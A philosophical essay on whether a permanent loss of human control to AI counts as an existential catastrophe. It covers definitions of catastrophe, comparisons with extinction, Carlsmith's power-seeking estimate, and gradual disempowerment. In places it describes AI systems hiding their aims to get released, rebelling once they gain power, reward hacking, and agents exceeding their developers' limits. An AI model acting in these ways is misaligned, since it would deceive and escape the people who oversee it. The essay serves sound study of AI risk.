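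Ord had endorsed the expected-value approach five years before his book, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The paper reaches this definition through two examples. In the first, a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A definition based on extinction would date the catastrophe to the eruption, although most of the damage came with the regime. Bostrom's definition correctly dates it to the regime. His definition is less helpful in the second example, where the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If people do later escape, calling the regime a catastrophe seems odd because the loss wasn't permanent, but refusing to call it one ignores how bad their prospects were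 when it began.

Under the new definition, the arrival of the regime is a catastrophe whatever happens later. Losing the remaining hope of escape would be a second catastrophe, while escaping would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. Humans could therefore lose control to AI systems, regain it a century later, and still have been through an existential catastrophe. But if humans were likely to waste the future and AI systems were likely to use it well, the handover itself would be a eucatastrophe.

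### When bad news counts as a catastrophe

The expected-value reading also has a problem, because expected value depends on people's probabilities, which change as they learn things. In Carlsmith's example, people discover that the universe is much smaller than they had thought. This would greatly reduce the expected value of the future, even though the universe had always been that size. It seems wrong to call such a discovery an existential catastrophe.

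Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case is more useful for thinking about human control. A dictatorship uses powerful AI to take over the world and make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. The catastrophe seems to happen when the dictators take over. If the public later learns that they can't be removed, that is terrible news, but the catastrophe has already happened.

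Greaves tests such cases with a formula. Let $E[V]$ be the expected value of the future as things stand, $E_C[V]$ its expected value given some event $C$, and $E_X[V]$ its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

where $\alpha$ is a large fraction. She suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. In the earlier example, the AI takeover costs 49 out of 50, or 98%, which passes either test.

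Whether the formula counts the discovery as a catastrophe depends on how one calculates the effect of $C$. Suppose the public thinks there is a 40% chance that the dictatorship is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if it isn't and nothing if it is. The expected value is 60. One method is to ask what people should believe once they learn that $C$ has happened. After seeing proof of permanence, they should expect almost nothing, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what $C$ would cause. Finding the proof doesn't make the regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 40% and the expected value at 60. (Strangely, this means giving some weight to the possibility that the proof is misleading.) By the same method, the astronomers' announcement isn't a catastrophe, because it didn't make the universe smaller.

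This seems a good answer to the problem of bad news, but the expected-value reading still needs an estimate of how well things would have gone otherwise. If humans had only a 2% chance of reaching the best future on their own, a takeover that reduced it to 1% would halve that chance but remove little expected value.

A definition based on events also fits badly with a gradual loss of control. Suppose each time people hand over another kind of decision, the expected value of the future falls by 4%. No single step loses a large fraction, so none is an existential catastrophe, yet 96 such steps would reduce an expected value of 50 to about 1. Greaves offers an alternative that compares the objective chances at two dates, whatever happened in between. This would count the gradual loss as an existential catastrophe, as long as the dates were far enough apart.

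### Is everything short of catastrophe a success?

Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi think this leaves out too much. They argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that the rule makes sense only if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy.

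They ask readers to imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government. It would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian institutions would make the future 5% worse for ever. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with the expression

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

where $P$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $K$ is the value of the future if people do avoid it, $x$ is the action, and $b$ is doing nothing. If the future without the world government is worth 100, the change in risk contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the change in quality contributes 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the government makes things worse by 4 overall, yet maxipok recommends it.

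MacAskill and Assadi also consider reasons for believing Dichotomy. Perhaps any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to the best possible, but an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care. Perhaps there is a low limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations would approach it. But there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, so futures could still differ enormously. Perhaps the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so that a civilisation either finds it or achieves next to nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi don't claim to know whether this is true. They reply that different groups may control different parts of space, so the total value would depend on how much of it the right groups held.

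That reply applies to Bales's example of humans who keep Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Suppose the AI systems waste their share and humans use theirs well. The future is then worth about a tenth of its possible value if humans keep a tenth of the galaxy, and half if they keep half. At some share the loss stops being "drastic", but any exact line would be arbitrary.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the essay, objected that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. The commenter also defended a weaker version of Dichotomy: most things that could become locked in and take civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. This is plausible for AI systems with aims unrelated to anything people value, but much less plausible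 for systems that share most but not all human values.

Whether an AI-run future counts as a catastrophe also depends on what it is compared with. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a human-run future 10, and an AI-run future 8. The AI-run future would then fall 92% short of the best, but only 20% short of what humans could have expected to achieve. If falling about 90% short of the best were enough for a catastrophe, the human-run future would be one too.

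### Comfort, sharing and tyranny

The first case is humans who live comfortably on payments from AI systems but have no influence. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends mostly on what the AI systems do elsewhere. If they fill the galaxy with worthwhile lives, it isn't one by either Bostrom's or Ord's definition. If they do nothing valuable with the galaxy, the answer depends on how large humanity's potential was. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which assumes a billion people at a time on an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years. A billion comfortable humans at a time could live all of those lives, so on that estimate humanity might lose nothing. But he also gives a lower bound of 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life across the reachable universe, which is 10<sup>16</sup> times as much as the comfortable humans would have. By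 that standard, humanity would have lost almost all of its potential, possibly without anyone noticing.

MacAskill and Assadi describe a bleak version of this case, in which a misaligned superintelligence conserves humans as humans have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe and stipulate that the resulting future has almost no value. But a future can lose most of its possible value without the people in it having terrible lives, a distinction that Ord's phrase "a terrible form, with little or no value" tends to obscure. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly noted that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow. The humans in it might be comfortable and rightly glad to be alive.

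A civilisation that humans share with AI systems could also be a success by these definitions, even if the AI systems made most of the decisions. If the AI systems were moral patients, their lives would count towards its value. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be right, but he wants humanity to choose it knowingly, and he limits his argument to disempowerment that nobody intended. His definition of catastrophe, however, depends on how good the possible futures are, so a shared civilisation that humans were forced into would be no more of a catastrophe than one they chose, if both were equally good and had equally good prospects. He also doubts that people could share power stably with misaligned systems, which would have reasons to keep seeking more of it, so a shared civilisation might be pleasant today and still have lost much of its expected value.

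Permanent human tyranny leaves humans in control, yet it is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. In Ord's scheme it would usually be an enforced dystopia. In Bostrom's it would be permanent stagnation if the tyrant blocked new technology, and flawed realisation if the tyrant used mature technology badly. Whether it counts as a catastrophe still depends on how good the resulting future is. MacAskill and Assadi note that a dictator with permanent power might aim at the worst possible future, the best, or anything in between. If the dictator wanted what was good and knew how to bring it about, billions of people might live well without having a say, and by these definitions that would not be an existential catastrophe.

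## How losing control differs from extinction

Extinction and a permanent loss of control can both count as existential catastrophes, but they would affect the people alive at the time very differently. Suppose that extinction means a sudden disaster that kills everyone, and that losing control means permanent disenfranchisement, with people still growing up, having children and dying much as they do now. Either could be gentler or harsher than this, and which is worse depends on the form each takes.

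### Who dies, and who could complain

Sudden extinction would kill about eight billion people. AI systems could take control without killing anyone, though a violent takeover might kill a great many.

Extinction seems to be bad for reasons beyond the deaths it causes. The philosopher Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them. That would still be true under AI rule, where a composer could leave her house to her daughter and a choir could go on singing her songs after she died.

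After extinction, nobody would be left to object, either. This matters to contractualists, who hold, following the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that the justification of a moral principle depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that, for contractualists, the value of future people's lives has to rest on some interest that those people actually have. It is hard to see what interests people have if they never exist. The eight billion people alive today could object to a principle that allowed their deaths, but it is much less clear that anyone could object on behalf of the generations who would have followed.

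If humans lost control, each new generation would exist and could object to having no say, but it couldn't easily object to the takeover itself. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) showed that large social changes affect who is born, because they affect who has children with whom and when. A few generations after a takeover, everyone alive would owe their existence to it. A girl born two centuries later couldn't say that she would have been freer if humans had stayed in charge, because then she would never have been born. She could still object that the AI systems were denying her a vote, and her children could make the same complaint about their own treatment.

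### Whether there would be a moment of loss

Human extinction, even a slow one, would end with a last person, but losing control could happen so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. Languages have ended in both ways. Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus, died in Turkey in October 1992 with Tevfik Esenç, its last fluent speaker. Latin has no such date because its speakers' descendants gradually came to speak Italian, Spanish and French, and nobody knows who was the last child to grow up speaking Latin.

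Much of the writing about AI catastrophes assumes that they would happen at a clear moment. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and contrasts two ways AI might cause one. On the decisive path, one superintelligent system causes the disaster. Because the system is connected to almost everything, the damage spreads quickly and nothing slows it down. Her example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people to stop them from switching it off.

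On the accumulative path, many AI systems each do limited damage in some part of society. Damage in one part worsens damage in others, and society gradually loses its ability to recover from shocks. Eventually, a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments constantly watch their citizens. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war instead of organising a recovery.

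This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

The accumulative path also has a recognisable moment, because a blackout across three continents would be obvious to everyone. Kasirzadeh's distinction is about what causes a catastrophe, and has little to do with how it would look to the people living through it. A quiet loss of control would need the slow build-up without the final collapse. People usually organise after a disaster, when they can see what has happened and agree that something must be done. If no day were much worse than the one before, they might never agree that it was time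 to act.

### How one outcome could lead to the other

Bales describes a causal link in each direction. Disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the important decisions and would no longer do so. Extinction would almost certainly bring disenfranchisement, because people who don't exist usually can't influence anything.

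The first link depends on his assumption that the AI systems don't care about human flourishing. Such systems might keep people only while people were useful to them, as armies once kept horses. If the systems did care about people, they might make extinction less likely, for instance by preventing a nuclear war.

Humans who survived losing control to AI might not survive for long, because even a small increase in the yearly risk of extinction matters a great deal over time. Suppose the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 each year with humans in charge. Humanity would then have about a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. If the yearly risk rose to 1 in 1,000 under AI rule, the chance of lasting that long would fall to about 37%. Losing control also differs from extinction in that people living under AI rule could still become worse off.

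### Parfit's comparison

Near the end of his book, Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he thought most people would disagree. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, which would be a fraction of a second if its possible history were a single day.

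In a fourth possible outcome, nobody dies but humans permanently lose control. The day it happened might look just like peace to someone living through it. Whether it ranks closer to peace or to the war that kills everyone depends on what happens during the billion years, and on why those years matter.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him about how bad extinction would be. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, and people who care more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress would regret the achievements that never came. If humans lost control, they could still write novels and prove theorems, so the second group would not lose everything they care about. But they also hope for a just world community, which humans would struggle to build without any say over how the world is run.

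### Adding up the life-years

According to what Parfit calls the Impersonal Total Principle, the best outcome, other things being equal, is the one with "the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living", so more good lives make the world better, whoever lives them.

Suppose that extinction takes 40 years of life from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion life-years in total. Suppose also that extinction and loss of control both forfeit a future of 10<sup>15</sup> life-years, which is what a population of one billion would live over a million years.

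| Life-years lost | Extinction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| By people now alive | 320 billion | 0 |
| From the future | 1,000,000 billion | 1,000,000 billion |
| Total | 1,000,320 billion | 1,000,000 billion |

On the total view, losing control is almost as bad as extinction, because the future is so large that the deaths of everyone on Earth make up only about 0.03% of the loss from extinction. Many people will find this hard to accept.

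The conclusion also follows from assuming that both outcomes forfeit all of the future's potential value. If people lived on under AI rule and enjoyed 1% of that value, it would be worth 10 trillion life-years, about 31 times as much as the lives lost in the extinction. Losing control would still be a catastrophe because it would waste the other 99%, but extinction would be much worse by the standard of anything that has happened so far. Someone who holds the total view therefore can't compare the two outcomes without a fairly exact idea of what life under AI rule would be like.

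The total view counts only the sum of wellbeing, so it gives no weight to control itself. It also has an implication that Parfit found very hard to accept and named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with wonderful lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, though their lives are barely worth living. If ten billion free people each had a life worth 100, the total view would rank their society below one in which AI systems kept more than a trillion people alive in drab conditions, with lives worth 1 each. It would also rank the drab society far above extinction. Readers who find this absurd have a reason to distrust the total view, and with it the claim that losing control is almost as bad as everyone dying.

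### Counting only the people who exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of this idea. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, sums it up as being in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". Her example is a third child she could have had but didn't. The child would have been happy and nobody else would have been worse off, but in her view the world is neither better nor worse for the child's absence.

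If the same is true of future generations, the 10<sup>15</sup> life-years drop out of the calculation. Extinction costs 320 billion life-years and losing control costs none, so extinction is far worse. Losing control would be bad only to the extent that it made life worse for the people who lived through it or were born later. (Whether having no say is itself a way of being worse off is a separate dispute.)

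This ranking assumes that extinction kills people. Roberts discusses Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone takes a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them unable to have children. She gives each existing person a well-being of 10 with the pill and 8 without it. Humanity dies out, but nobody dies early, so the 320 billion becomes zero. Someone who counts only the interests of people who will exist would find it hard to object to this kind of extinction, and might even prefer it to a loss of control that people minded.

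Jeff McMahan, another philosopher Roberts discusses, thinks that taking the pill would make things worse. He regards human extinction as the worst practically possible outcome. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to create a child who would have a miserable life. He argues that if the child's misery is a reason against creating it, a happy child's happiness should be a reason in favour. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, while the happy child who is never born doesn't exist in the world where it misses out. She thinks only losses to people who exist, or will exist, in a world can count against that world.

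An uncomfortable result of her reply is that miserable people born under AI rule would count against survival, but happy people would not count in its favour. So the case for survival rests mainly on the remaining years of people now alive, while the case against it could grow with every generation. Extinction is far worse than losing control only if later generations have decent lives.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick, then a philosopher at Princeton, offers a different reason for wanting humanity to last. He contrasts the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is worth sustaining for its own sake. Many people think of a great painting or a species of whale in this way. Someone who thinks humanity has final value could be neutral about adding happy people and still regard extinction as a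 terrible loss, even if it came through Glover's pill.

If humans lost control but survived, humanity would still exist, at least in the ordinary sense. But *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on what the word refers to, points out that Frick asks what the survival of humanity means without answering the question. If the species is what is valuable, AI rule might leave it untouched, but if it is a civilisation that directs itself, much of its value would be gone even though people survived.

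In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) cites Narveson and Frick when he lists ways to deny that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He describes these as reasons for thinking that "a future without humanity" would not be catastrophic. But a disempowered humanity may survive for a very long time, and neutrality about creating people is no reason to be neutral about how their lives go. Also, not everyone who shares Frick's view of humanity's value would accept a future without humanity.

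### Benatar's pessimism

Thorstad also cites David Benatar, a South African philosopher who argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar thinks the absence of suffering is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. A person who is never born avoids all the suffering of life and isn't deprived of anything. Since every actual life contains some suffering, he concludes that never existing is always better.

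It would therefore be good, in his view, if humanity died out because people stopped having children. He believes death harms people who already exist, so he would not welcome a massacre. If humans survived but lost control, who made the decisions would matter much less than how many more people were born and how much they suffered. A comfortable society run by AI systems for a million years would be worse than gentle extinction because it would involve a million years of births, and a human-run society of the same size and comfort would be just as bad.

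Few people accept Benatar's conclusion, partly because it implies that even a very happy life with one toothache in it was not worth starting. But someone can reject his conclusion and still think that some lives are not worth starting. If most lives under AI rule were like that, even an optimist about human life could agree with Benatar about that future.

### Worse than extinction, or better than nothing

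Survival would be worse than extinction only if enough people had lives so bad that it would be better not to live them. That might not take long. Suppose everyone now alive lives well for another 40 years under AI rule, but their descendants, eight billion at a time, have lives as bad as ordinary lives are good. On the total view, 40 years of such lives would cancel out the benefit of the present generation's survival, and every further year would make survival worse compared with extinction. Roberts has a similar worry about McMahan's position. If extinction is the very worst outcome, it seems to remain worse than survival in many cases where survival makes life much worse for a large number of people.

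It is less clear why AI systems would keep people in misery. Bales suggests that systems with open-ended goals might try to get as much work as possible out of humans, but he also points out that very capable systems would gain little from this, since they could do the work better themselves. Systems that didn't care about people would probably be more likely to neglect them or let them die out than to run labour camps across the planet for thousands of years. Lasting misery on that scale seems to require a particular motive, such as cruelty or the use of human suffering as a threat. That makes it less likely, though the suffering could be so great that even a small chance of it matters.

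During the Cold War, people argued about a similar choice under the slogan "better red than dead". McMahan (1986) thought this comparison was too narrow, since a nuclear war would also affect people in other countries and future generations. Those who preferred to be "red" could add that a population that survives may still see its situation improve. In 1990, for example, Czechs and Hungarians voted in free elections.

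The same can be said of people under AI rule, even if their prospects are poor. A 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering the whole future in the example would be worth a trillion life-years, about three times the toll of the extinction. Even if they never recovered it, they would still have friends, jokes and birthdays. The Soviet comparison may be too encouraging, because Soviet leaders grew old and relied on other people to carry out their orders, and AI systems might do neither. But unless life became worse than death, people who lost control would lose no more than the victims of extinction, and probably much less.

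### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. They then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

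The researchers gave this task to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, randomly assigning each to one of five versions. The table shows the share who, like Parfit, thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
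| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit seems to have been right about most people. Schubert and colleagues concluded that participants focused on the immediate victims and tended to overlook the long-term future. The zebra and sterility versions, meant to draw attention away from the victims, raised the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, though the American result for sterility narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate sample of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking agreed with Parfit without prompting.

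The utopia result is harder to interpret. That version contained a promise of a wonderful future, but participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the missing happiness. People who survived under AI rule might keep their knowledge and culture.

More recent surveys suggest that most people, but not all, consider extinction bad. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample of 143 to 251 people each. Across the samples, 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations,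 and the pain of those who died. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These questions were about extinction, so the answers can't show how people would rank it against a loss of control. If people mostly respond to immediate victims, they would probably find a bloodless loss of control much less bad than extinction, and perhaps less bad than a catastrophe that killed 80% of the population. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth outcome to Schubert and colleagues' three, in which everyone lives but humans never again make the important decisions. It would be worth running the study both with and without the reminder about the long-term future, since the reminder might make people much more troubled by an outcome in which nobody dies.

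## How control could pass from humans to machines

Researchers mostly describe two routes by which humans could lose control to AI systems. The systems might seize power against people's wishes, or people might hand over jobs and decisions one by one until humans had little left to decide. A third route is a deliberate handover, in which humanity chooses to leave the future to AI systems that it considers "worthy descendants". The phrase comes from *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

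### Carlsmith's six premises

In his April 2021 report, Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of the first route occurring by 2070. He chose that date because many of his readers, or their children, would live to see whether he was right. The systems he worries about can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They can also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

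| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
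| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He assigns each credence on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the credences gives his probability that every premise is true, about 5%.

The third premise is partly about what developers will be tempted to release. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would not seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that won't seek power in the situations it meets, and they can test it, limit its abilities and monitor it. A dangerous system also has to look attractive enough to release, perhaps because it hides its aims or because its developers overestimate their control over it. He finds all this hard to judge.

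A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the disempowerment of nearly everyone. Carlsmith thinks people might well stop the process before it got that far. Nuclear accidents helped turn the United States and other countries away from nuclear power, and scientists have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Frightening failures by AI systems could similarly lead to bans and treaties. But safer methods may cost more, so careful developers could fall behind careless ones. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, until circumstances changed and it had more to gain by rebelling.

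Carlsmith warns readers not to rely much on the total. People are often reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to produce a smaller number. His three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that he discusses the subject mostly with people who worry about it.

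In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because many companies in 2026 use AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, which nobody could buy in 2021. Anyone repeating the exercise would probably assign much higher probabilities to the first two premises. Raising those two to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an estimate of almost 10%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

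In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends a similar chain of four premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

### Why AI could gain power without taking it from people

Both arguments depend on AI systems gaining power at humans' expense, and Bales points out that this doesn't follow automatically. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire money, computers and energy, because they would help it achieve that goal. Researchers call this idea "instrumental convergence". It concerns power-to, which one party can gain without anyone losing it, rather than power over people. An argument that moves directly from "AI systems will gain power" to "humans will lose power" therefore uses "power" in two different senses.

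Bales considers two reasons why a system that wanted the power to achieve its goals might also seek power over people: to use their labour, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But these reasons apply only within a range of ability he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A system below this range is too weak to overpower humanity, and one above it has little reason to control people because it can do everything better than they can and has nothing to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, some systems will presumably pass through the zone. Any system able to overpower humanity might also be able to manage without people, though, in which case the zone doesn't exist.

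Even a system inside the zone might do better by paying people than by threatening them. Countries often trade for the products of each other's labour because war is expensive and they might lose. Trade also gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. If an AI system attacked people, they would try to shut it down using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and some independent systems might side with them.

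Bales notes, however, that research on war suggests that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. Trade might therefore protect people best in a world with a single advanced AI system, but they would then have no other system to turn to for help.

AI systems could also harm people by taking the land, energy or raw materials that people need, even if the systems' goals don't involve people. This requires systems whose goals take a great deal of resources to satisfy, but it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. A program that aims only to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute has no use for the world's farmland, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more resources. Bales thinks it is an open question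 whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind, and he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad is more sceptical. He thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three different claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore try to get power.
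3. Many would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Most people accept the first claim, but the argument for a seizure of power needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he is glad to receive a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to control all of humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

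One reply is that AI systems may lack these scruples because training can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one simple system for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed watering, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue, but he argues that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To disempower humanity, a system would need to have far too little aversion to doing so, or care about something else so much that nothing could outweigh it.

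Thorstad also thinks language models understand what people mean much better than these simple systems did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that gave everyone tumours because this was the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

His test doesn't show much. A model can give the right answer in a conversation and still behave differently when it is working towards a target, and some agents have since gone beyond the limits their developers set. (None has come anywhere near disempowering humanity.)

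The bank example is better, and Thorstad is right that such a strong claim needs a strong argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument, using a model in which keeping one's options open helps with most goals. Thorstad argues that this doesn't establish the third claim either.

Still, the comparison with human beings understates the risk in one way. If one person in a million would seize a country given the chance, the other 999,999 can usually stop them. But copies of an AI model have much the same dispositions, so if one copy would do it, a million others might too. People could also lose control without any single system taking all of it. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about the power that misaligned systems gain "in aggregate", and many systems that each took a little more than they should could together leave people with almost none.

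### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without any AI system seeking power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human needs fairly well, if imperfectly. This is partly because people deliberately steer these institutions, for instance by voting, boycotting companies and going on strike, and partly because the institutions can't work without people. Factories need workers, armies need soldiers and films need audiences, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually breaks down. Nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that didn't need people, so it is hard to tell how well one would serve them.

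The economy depends on people as both workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn the money to buy coffee by doing useful work for others, and farmers grow coffee because people will pay for it. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would no longer give people the money to buy it.

Firms would have good reasons to replace people with AI systems. They can copy an AI system, run it around the clock, and face fewer rules and taxes than they would with an employee. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose to one that didn't. Some effects could arrive before the machines do, because students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill that a machine may soon have. Fewer people would then learn the skill, which would make the machine necessary.

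People could still find work even if machines were better at everything, because, as economists might argue, hiring a person can be worthwhile when the machines have something more valuable to do. But the work might not pay enough to live on. Nobody will pay a translator more for a day's work than an AI system charges for the same pages, which might be ten cents.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay well off through investments or state payments, but they account for a shrinking share of the economy, and most of what it produces has nothing to do with them. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as the economy booms. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything, so good pay in the early years would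 not show that workers were safe.

A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas and habits compete to spread, and so far they have all depended on people to do so. A recipe or a good way of settling disputes lasts because it helps the people who use it. Harmful ideas can spread too, but a community that adopts a ruinous one tends to shrink or lose out to its neighbours, which limits the damage. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, show how this limit works, although they were not harmful. They numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, an idea could thrive even if its human followers did badly.

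Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers covered it, so Sydney became part of later models' training text. Even models from other companies could then adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but Sydney spread partly because models could easily imitate it.

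### A state that lives off AI profits

States have historically needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff the administration. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was a major reason governments became more responsive to the people they ruled.

A government that spends $100 billion a year might raise $80 billion of it by taxing people's wages and purchases. A long general strike that halved that revenue would cost it $40 billion, so ministers would probably negotiate. If AI companies did most of the country's work, $95 billion might instead come from taxes on their profits and only $5 billion from everyone else. The same strike would then cost the government $2.5 billion, and ministers could wait for it to end instead of negotiating.

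Some oil-producing countries are already in a similar position. Political scientists call them "rentier states", and Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. Saudi Arabia, for example, charges its citizens no income tax and has never held a national election, though it gives them free health care. This result isn't inevitable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But most adult Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

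Governments also need people to carry out their orders. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after their officers told them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. A ruler with automated police and weapons wouldn't have to worry about such a mutiny. With enough surveillance, the ruler might also be able to stop a protest before it began.

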